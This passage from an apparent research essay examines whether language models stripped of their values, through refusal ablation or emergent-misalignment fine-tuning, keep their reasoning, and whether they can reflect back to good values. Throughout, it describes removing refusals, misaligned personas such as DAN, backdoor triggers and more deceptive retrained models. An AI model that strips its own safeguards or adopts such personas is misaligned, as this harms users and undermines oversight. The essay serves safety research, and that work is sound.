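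Language models are much larger, so random damage would probably not produce a double dissociation in them either. But the methods used to strip a model are targeted. Arditi and colleagues searched for the direction that best controlled refusal, and Orgad and colleagues picked out weights that mattered for harmful answers and not for ordinary tasks. In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, a search like this would be like looking for the one copy in 13,720 with the rare pattern. A successful search shows that the two abilities can be separated, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the network normally keeps them separate.

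Davies makes a more general reply. Neuropsychologists, he argues, never needed a double dissociation to prove anything, because it is evidence like any other and has to be weighed against rival explanations. The odds change as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | separate systems) / P(evidence | one system)

He takes the probability for one system from Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment. The chance that two randomly damaged copies show the two opposite patterns is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. If networks with two separate routes produce the opposite patterns more often than that, a double dissociation favours separate routes, although other evidence may still favour a single route. Nobody had measured how often networks with two routes produce them.

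By the same formula, a single dissociation is weak evidence that a language model has separate components. Suppose fine-tuning would remove refusal and leave benchmark scores intact in 90% of experiments if the components were separate, and in 60% if the model were a shared network with lightly trained refusals. Observing this result once multiplies the odds of separate components by only 1.5, so someone who started at 50% should move to 60%.

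How often each half of a double dissociation occurs also matters. A network with one route produced 126 cases of one pattern for each case of the other, whereas a network with two routes should produce the two patterns more evenly. So we should expect heavily one-sided results if the abilities share a system and one of them is more fragile.

Davies also lists assumptions behind the inference, and language models satisfy them only partly. One is that damage takes things away and adds nothing. Deleting a direction comes close to this, although Marshall and colleagues found that it can leave activations at a level the network never normally has. Fine-tuning doesn't fit at all because it teaches the model something, so a model that gives reckless advice after being trained on it is not like a patient who has lost an ability.

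A double dissociation usually combines two patients, so the inference also depends on all healthy people sharing the same mental architecture. In language models, researchers can avoid this assumption by damaging two copies of the same model. Comparisons between different models still depend on the models sharing the same internal organization, which looks doubtful.

### An agent with one number for harm

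A very simple agent shows how values can reverse without any change in reasoning. It gives each action a score and picks the action with the highest:

score = *a* × benefit + *b* × harm

Action A has benefit 5 and harm 1, and action B has benefit 7 and harm 6. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the agent scores A at 4 and B at 1, and picks A. If someone changes *b* to +1, the scores become 6 and 13, and it picks B. Its estimates of benefit and harm haven't changed, and neither has its arithmetic. The table shows the results for values of *b* between −1 and +1.

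| *b* | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | A |
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | A |
| −0.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 7 | B |
| +1 | 6 | 13 | B |

The choice changes at *b* = −0.4. An agent that has lost half its aversion to harm therefore still passes this test, while one that has lost 70% fails, even though it still counts harm as bad.

Changing *b* alone reverses the agent's conduct, so one could call *b* a separate component. In that loose sense values and reasoning are separate in this agent, and line 3 of the argument from stripping is true. But a moral faculty would have to do some judging, and *b* contains no knowledge and only sets how much a judgement counts. Another part of the agent estimates who gets hurt and how badly, and the reversed agent depends on that part just as much, since it now seeks harm out. It would therefore be misleading to report, from the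 agent's choices and arithmetic alone, that its moral faculty had been removed.

The example also shows why damage might spread from reasoning to conduct but not back. If *b* stays at −1 but the agent misreads the harm of action B as 0, B scores 7 and A still scores 4, so the agent picks B. It dislikes harm as much as before, but it chooses the harmful action because its estimate is wrong. An agent with accurate estimates can still behave badly if its values are bad. If values in a language model are an adjustable setting, researchers should find it easy to spoil conduct without harming reasoning, and hard to do the reverse.

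This agent can show only so much, because its designer has already separated harms from benefits and decided what counts as harm. Someone who thinks values and reasoning are entangled could say that the moral thinking happened in those choices, and that *b* is what is left over. Also, no language model is known to contain such a formula. The refusal direction is perhaps the closest thing to *b*, but emergent misalignment changes many tendencies at once, so it is harder to describe as one number.

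### The missing half

Researchers would also need to damage a model's reasoning while leaving its values intact to show a double dissociation between the two. Almost all the evidence from language models is about removing values while preserving reasoning, and even that separation is incomplete, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing refusal usually lowered reasoning models' scores on hard benchmarks.

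No published experiment seems to have been designed to show the reverse, that a model can lose its reasoning while keeping its values. One may exist under another name, since researchers who compress models or delete knowledge from them also cause damage and have their own reasons for measuring it. Several known results come close, but each has a problem.

- Small chat models reason poorly and still refuse. The smallest model that Arditi and colleagues tested, with 1.8 billion weights, refused nearly all harmful requests. But a small model is a different model, not a damaged copy of a large one.
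- Training on secure code made some models much less coherent without making them broadly misaligned. But incoherence is not the same as poor reasoning, and the usual measure ignores incoherent answers, so a model with damaged output can seem to have kept its values.
- Training on false mathematics made Domingues and colleagues' models much worse at mathematics, and they still passed Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But they also became more deceptive, and the training had taught them to give false answers, so it was not simply damage to reasoning.

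Some papers report double dissociations in language models, but not between values and reasoning. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), for example, separates refusals of harmful requests from refusals of prompts about the model itself, in a Gemma model with nine billion weights. Removing 250 features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every prompt about itself. Removing 250 other features cut refusals of prompts about itself from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing random features changed nothing. The second result is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a judge model classified most of the responses that replaced formal refusals as deflections, not real answers.

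Shi uses the phrase for two directions, one that tracks how a moral question is framed and one that tracks the verdict. The finding rests on correlations in an undamaged network, so it shows that the model represents framing and verdict separately, but not that the model can lose one and keep the other.

Reblitz-Richardson's results come closer to a double dissociation, between refusal and moral judgement. OLMo-3 lost its refusals and kept its judgement, while Llama, at half-strength ablation, lost some of its judgement and kept its refusals. Ablating the persona direction in Llama left its judgement almost unchanged, so ablating an important direction doesn't always cause this loss. But Llama's loss at half strength was only four scenarios, and the two models seem to produce refusals in different ways. Combining their results into a double dissociation would assume that the models share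 an architecture, which the results call into question.

In a proper test, researchers would take two copies of one chat model and remove refusal from the first. In the second, they would delete weights that matter for long chains of reasoning but not for refusal, choosing those weights without using any moral questions. They would then give both copies hard reasoning problems, harmful requests and moral cases. The cases should state who gets hurt and how badly. Otherwise the copy with damaged reasoning could fail them by misjudging the harm, as the agent did with action B.

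### Evidence that would separate the three readings

A double dissociation would not by itself settle whether a language model's values and reasoning are separate components. Combined with other results, it could support one account over the others of what happens in a model whose values have been removed.

The strongest evidence that moral judgement is a separate faculty would be a double dissociation in copies of one model, large enough to pass Shallice's comparison between patients. One intervention would ruin moral judgement on unfamiliar cases but spare hard reasoning and judgements about manners, prudence and evidence, while the other would ruin hard reasoning but spare moral judgement. The pattern should hold when researchers change the test items, since Guest and colleagues found that a different set of items can reverse a dissociation. Liga and colleagues found that the same attention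 heads serve moral and other judgements, which currently counts against a separate faculty.

To show that a model's values are an adjustable setting, researchers would need to find a quantity that moves its conduct from good to bad and back without changing its estimates of who would be hurt and how badly. With the setting reversed, the model should also be as good at long harmful tasks as it was at long harmless ones. Damage to those estimates should spoil its conduct every time, so repeated failure to find a model that behaves well despite such damage would fit this account and count against the view that values are a separate faculty.

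If a model's values and abilities are entangled, removing the values should still reduce its abilities when researchers use more precise methods, and should do so more than random changes of the same size. The reduction should also be larger than late training explains, so removing an equally strong but morally neutral habit learned at the same stage of training should reduce the model's abilities less.

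## Can a stripped model reason its way back to its old values?

People sometimes realize on reflection that they have changed for the worse. A manager who has started cutting corners may see that she would condemn the same conduct in a colleague, and stop. If moral reflection is just general reasoning applied to one's own values, a language model that has lost its good values but kept its reasoning should be able to do the same. It could compare its answers with what it knows about right and wrong and correct any mismatch, so it should behave better the longer it reasons. If reasoning instead only helps a model pursue whatever values it has, more reasoning should only make it better at acting on its new ones.

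The simple agent that scores actions by benefit and harm shows how reasoning could fail to restore old values. Suppose someone has changed its weight for harm from −1 to +1, so that it now picks action B, and the agent considers changing the weight back. It predicts that it would then pick action A. But it can only compare the two futures with its current scoring, which gives A 6 points and B 13, so it keeps the new weight. An agent whose weight is still −1 follows the same steps, scores A at 4 and B at 1, and keeps the old weight, and neither agent makes a mistake.

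A stripped language model may have more to reason from than this agent does. If fine-tuning changed its conduct but not the principles it endorses, the model could reflect on those principles and use them to correct its conduct, provided it recognized the mismatch.

### Do stripped models notice the change?

The models that Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers rated themselves as more harmful, but their stated preferences had also shifted toward harm. The researchers gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it when it served their goals. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the good option) to 1 (always choosing the harmful one), the original models scored 0.00 and the retrained ones 0.92. The retrained models described their new character fairly accurately and gave no sign of objecting to it.

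Their answers to a standard questionnaire about moral foundations changed less. The average went from −0.17 to 0.09 on a scale from −0.5 (the original model's orientation) to 0.5 (the opposite), ending closer to indifference than to an inverted morality. The researchers warn that some items are ambiguous.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that a model's self-knowledge depends on its training data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on six datasets, including bad legal and security advice from Chua and colleagues' *Thought Crime* (2025), a study of emergent misalignment in reasoning models. They gave each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

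The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet both groups gave harmful answers. With ten answers to each question, the first three models gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions, and the other three did so for 65%, 97% and 92%. The researchers call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas.

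Each model was also shown one of its own answers next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time, but it picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was mostly harmless.

Counting the worst of ten answers may exaggerate how wrong the inverted models are about themselves. The insecure-code model's 65% could come from giving harmful answers only 10% of the time, and a model that behaves well the other 90% isn't badly wrong to call itself aligned. But this doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the legal and security models produced harmful answers about as often as the coherent ones and still described themselves as aligned.

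The inverted models seem the better candidates for self-correction, since they still describe themselves as decent and disown their worst answers. But they would have to recognize that those answers are harmful, and the models were poor at this. All of them underrated the harm in their harmful answers and overrated it in their harmless ones, and showing them the answer helped only a little. The researchers point out that any noisy rating drifts towards the middle of the scale, so the pattern may not reflect distorted moral judgment.

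A preliminary look at the activations also suggested that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lie along nearly perpendicular directions. If so, a model could change how it describes itself without changing what it does. Weckauff and colleagues also note that a coherent model may not be introspecting. A model playing a villain can say it is a villain because the character would say so.

### What misaligned models write when they reason

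Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can check it for moral second thoughts. Wang and colleagues examined the reasoning of o3-mini models they had rewarded for inaccurate answers through reinforcement learning. The original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained models sometimes named characters such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or "DAN", a jailbreak character whose name is short for "do anything now". The retrained models named such characters on substantially more questions than models rewarded for accurate advice did.

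In these cases the model seems to settle who is speaking and then work out what that character would say, as the setting account predicts. But the experiment was biased against reflection, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a rewarded answer. Any reasoning that led the model away from giving bad advice would have lost reward. A fairer test would corrupt the model with its reasoning switched off and turn the reasoning on afterwards.

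*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compared four Qwen3 models, none of them stripped of their values, with and without their thinking mode. With thinking on, they solved more mathematics problems, and they also gave misaligned responses more often, at every model size. The paper attributes this partly to reasoning patterns that save effort in place of careful analysis. More careful reasoning might therefore still improve conduct, although the thinking in these models was already good enough to raise their mathematics scores.

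Including written reasoning in the corrupting training can limit the damage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad behaviour with and without the reasoning that had led to it. Including the reasoning reduced the misalignment that later reappeared in particular contexts. They suggest that the reasoning supplied a harmless explanation for the behaviour, for instance that the user had asked for a wrong answer, so the training pushed the model less toward a worse character. Limiting the spread of misalignment in this way is different from reversing it once it has spread.

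### Refusals that disappear at the end of the reasoning

Some reasoning models seem about to refuse a harmful request and then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from a model's activations how likely it is to refuse. They applied it at every point in the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly aligned models, the estimated probability rose and stayed about as high as in well-behaved models of the same family. It then dropped sharply in the last few positions, where fixed markers close the reasoning, and the models often answered the request.

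The models with the drop included Llama and Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop at the same point. Nobody had set out to remove the imitating models' refusals, so the nearest comparison is Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal.

When the researchers ended the reasoning early and forced an answer, the models refused more often and the drop in their refusal score shrank. If reflection restored good conduct, cutting it short should have made them worse. A small number of attention heads caused the drop, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 10%.

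The high score may not represent an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so the examples differed in subject as well as in whether the model refused. The probe may partly detect that a request is harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found that models represent separately from refusal. On that reading, the models recognized the harm throughout without deciding whether to refuse, so the last step did not overturn a good decision.

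The refusals were easy to restore. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the 700 safety examples where the drop was largest. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Scores on a hard knowledge test fell by one point or less.

Endorsing something in words may also fail to restore the internal state that normally goes with it. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports that questioning a proposition lowered a signal linked to refusal in 99 of 105 samples, and that explicitly reaffirming the proposition recovered only 63% of the loss. Adding back a missing component of the activations restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases. A model that reflected and concluded in writing that it ought to refuse might therefore still not refuse.

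### Moral arguments and moral choices

Reflection can correct a model's conduct only if the model's moral arguments affect what it does. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested this in 13 ordinary models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and asked it to answer directly, reason step by step, or answer as a moral philosopher.

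Language models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first two stages reason from punishment and self-interest, at the next two from social expectations and rules, and at the last two from abstract principles. The table compares the tested models' answers with typical human figures.

| Stage | Share of models' answers | Typical human share |
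|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Even the smallest model, with eight billion weights, argued mostly from abstract principles. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average stage only from 5.20 to 5.48, and the differences between the three ways of prompting were not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" because they think post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way.

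They also checked whether the arguments matched the choices. Across all models the association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), so the two mostly matched. But some models gave high-minded arguments for choices that suited a lower stage. The mismatch was largest in gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. The small mismatch in the reasoning models gives some support to the idea that models that reason better act more consistently with their principles.

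The mismatch test has a weakness, which is that it is hard to say what makes a choice low-stage. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, because someone can defend stealing the drug, or not stealing it, at any stage. The judges were also language models trained in much the same way as the ones they scored, and Kasat and colleagues accept that the top stages resemble what post-training rewards, which makes the ventriloquism interpretation somewhat circular. They did not check the scores against human raters.

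If the finding holds, a stripped, misaligned model asked to reflect could write a fine argument about human dignity, as even small models readily do, and then act as it would have acted anyway. Anyone testing for recovery would have to look at what the model does after reflecting.

### When a model's own judgement retrains it

The nearest thing to a test of self-correction after fine-tuning comes from Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*. He fine-tuned a four-billion-weight Qwen3 chat model on insecure code and added what he calls a conscience step. The model answers a question, then judges whether its own answer was ethical. If it judges that the answer was not, it writes an ethical alternative, and training teaches it to prefer the alternative. The combined training error is

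total error = error on the code task + 0.1 × error on the preferences

With the conscience step, the model learned to write insecure code as well as before, and its average alignment score on 24 unrelated questions did not fall. Kolář also applied the method to copies that had already become misaligned, saved at various points in training, and every one recovered. He concludes that the model could still tell right from wrong after the fine-tuning. Results were similar whether the ethical question was based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, what Jesus would do or what a reasonable law-abiding person would do.

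This supports the claim that moral judgement survives, but the misalignment may have been slight. In a comparison of methods, the model scored 91 out of 100 with the conscience step and 85 without any protection. Kolář notes that the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that no person would call misaligned. He also describes the judge of the model's conduct as a frozen copy of the model, and it is unclear whether the copy was made before or after the corruption. If it was made before, a sound model corrected a corrupted one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main tests use one small model.

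The recovery also may not depend on ethics. Weckauff and colleagues took models that had become misaligned through training on bad advice and trained them further on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. Harmful answers became less common, and training on examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced them by a similar amount. In both sets, the speaker is an AI system talking about its own nature, which may be enough to bring back the default assistant character.

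Other researchers had trained a Llama model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Kolář's method had nothing to correct without the trigger, because the model gave good answers and correctly judged them to be good. When the trigger was present, the model recognized its bad answers in the conscience step, and training corrected them. Reflection works on behavior a model can observe in itself, so without the right cues it would miss the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

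Self-description can also increase misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment fell when a model was trained to distinguish its own writing from other models' writing, and rose when training scrambled its sense of which texts were its own. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's self-reports spread the misalignment as much as fine-tuning on the original bad data did. A corrupted model that reflected at length and then learned from what it had written might therefore entrench its new character.

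In all of these experiments, researchers, rather than the model, decided that the model's judgements should change its weights. Researchers don't seem to have published any test of whether a stripped model behaves better after it has had time to reflect but no retraining.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which several intact models repeatedly revised their own instructions. The values common to all the models appeared in the first version, and later revisions mostly added detail about context. GPT-4o kept the same value words through more than 100 revisions, although a blind judge could not tell its successive changes apart. The paper warns that stable statements of value do not guarantee stable behaviour. Still, the models preserved the values they began with, much as the simple agent does, which gives little reason to expect a model that begins with bad values to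 revise its way to good ones.

### What stripped models imply about orthogonality

These models give some support to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They are real systems that pass examinations, write software and give callous advice, and people have made them cheaply from well-behaved ones. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the work on emergent misalignment shows "you can very effectively steer a model toward whatever objective you want".

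They also weaken an argument against worrying about misaligned AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's point that language models understand morality well, and so are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. A model that recognizes a request as harmful and helps anyway understands morality but doesn't act on it. This doesn't refute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point, which is about systems that misread what people want. A stripped model that understands its user and does harm on request is a different danger.

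There are two reasons not to take the models as proof of the thesis. Its critics mostly make a claim about minds far more intelligent than ours, so a badly behaved chat model with seven billion weights is not a counterexample. Researchers also did only modest testing of the abilities the models kept.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes Bostrom as saying that intelligence and final goals are, with some caveats, "independent variables". That can mean that every combination is possible or that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Height and weight are roughly independent in the first sense but not the second, since a person of almost any height can have almost any weight, yet taller people are usually heavier. Stripped models are evidence that an unusual combination can exist, but they aren't evidence of which combinations training tends to produce, because somebody made each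 of them, on purpose or by accident, from a model with ordinary values.

The models also probably never held their values by reflection. Someone who has worked out for herself why cruelty is wrong can work it out again after a lapse, but if she only learned to say so, she has no reasoning to reconstruct. If post-training mostly taught models a manner of speaking, as Kasat and colleagues suspect, then losing it does not test whether reasoned values would survive. A critic of the thesis could accept every result on stripped models and still object that none of those models had reasoned its way to its values.

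The range of values that people have put into models is also narrow. Heylighen argues that a language model picks steps towards a goal because they look plausible given human writing, not because they would in principle serve the goal. He concludes that such a model would not turn the world into paperclips. The misaligned models fit his description fairly well, since they recommend the sort of crimes that bad people commit in books and news reports. Nobody has fine-tuned a model to single-mindedly count sand grains and plan for years to get more sand. So the models support the claim that ability can go with many human characters, good and bad, which is much weaker than the claim that it can go with almost any final goal.

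#### Vice that spreads

Emergent misalignment also supports a more hopeful reading. If teaching a model to write insecure code makes it cruel in conversation, then honest work and kindness must be connected inside it, and teaching it one good habit may encourage others. Wang and colleagues' re-alignment experiments are consistent with this, since training on good health advice made a model that had learned to write insecure code behave better in general.

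Even people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic have partly conceded the point. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one". It takes the result as a sign that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than expected in the period before they become dangerously capable.

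This reading concerns how values relate to one another, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns how they relate to intelligence. If a model's good traits were so tightly linked that it had to have all of them or none, only two characters would be possible, but a very capable model could still have either. Such links make good values easier to instil together, and for the same reason easier to lose together.

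The binding could also be a by-product of learning from human writing, and a system that gained most of its ability by other means might not group the traits the same way. Weckauff and colleagues' results are a reason for caution even about present models, since different kinds of bad data produced models that behaved equally badly but described themselves in opposite ways.

### An experiment that would decide

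A decisive test would give a stripped model the chance to reflect, leave its weights alone, and see whether its conduct improves. Researchers would start with one open-weight reasoning model and fine-tune a copy on bad advice with its reasoning switched off, so that the training could not shape how it reasons. They would then compare the following ways of using the same copy:

- it answers new questions at once;
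- it first reasons for a set length about something unrelated, such as a geometry problem;
- it first reasons for the same length about its own past answers, and whether it wants to go on giving answers like them;
- it first reads a reflection that the original, uncorrupted model wrote about those answers.

The geometry problem tests whether length alone makes a difference, because Rao and colleagues found that the length of training answers explained much of an apparent recovery. The borrowed reflection tests whether reading moral text is enough to bring back the old assistant character. The instruction to reflect should contain no moral words and name no standard, because asking a model whether it has been ethical, as Kolář did, reveals the answer the questioner hopes for.

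If a stripped model improves after reflection, researchers would need other copies to interpret the change. Reflection might weaken whatever a model learned last, so one copy should learn a harmless quirk, such as always recommending trains over planes. For another, researchers would give a pre-trained model a callous character throughout its post-training and then briefly fine-tune it on good advice. This copy should stay good if reflection leads to good values, but turn callous again if reflection only brings back the older and deeper training.

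| Copy of the model | If moral reflection is general reasoning | If values are a setting that reasoning serves | If reflection only revives earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | Improves, and more with longer reflection | Does not improve, and may plan harm more skilfully | Improves |
| Trained on a harmless quirk | Keeps the quirk | Keeps the quirk | Loses the quirk |
| Callous, then briefly trained to be good | Stays good | Stays good | Turns callous again |
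| Trained on bad advice, with weakened reasoning | Improves less | Does not improve | Improves about as much |

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design for the measurements. It asks a model which values it would encourage in a situation, then asks for a quick reply to the person involved, and then for a reply after structured reasoning. Comparing the three would show whether reflection changed the values the model states, how it acts, or both. Some questions should include cues from the bad training data, to catch misalignment that appears only with those cues. Researchers should report the share of all answers that are misaligned, since reporting the worst of ten answers exaggerates the problem. The copies should also take hard reasoning tests, because a failure to recover means little if the model can no longer reason well.

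Removing values could also damage a model's ability to criticize itself. The altered models that Fafuła tested used fewer words of doubt and justified their decisions at a different length. The test should therefore include a non-moral check, such as asking each copy to find the errors in its own faulty proofs.

The required sample size is manageable. If 30% of the corrupted copy's answers are misaligned and reflection cuts this to 20%, researchers would need about 290 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if answers to the same question tend to be alike.

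Reflection should help the models in Weckauff and colleagues' first group, which still describe themselves as decent, more than those that call themselves misaligned, because the first group has a standard to appeal to. If neither group improved, defenders of moral reasoning could still say that the models were not reasoning well enough. Repeating the experiment with models of increasing ability would test this objection, which implies that recovery should become more common as reasoning improves.
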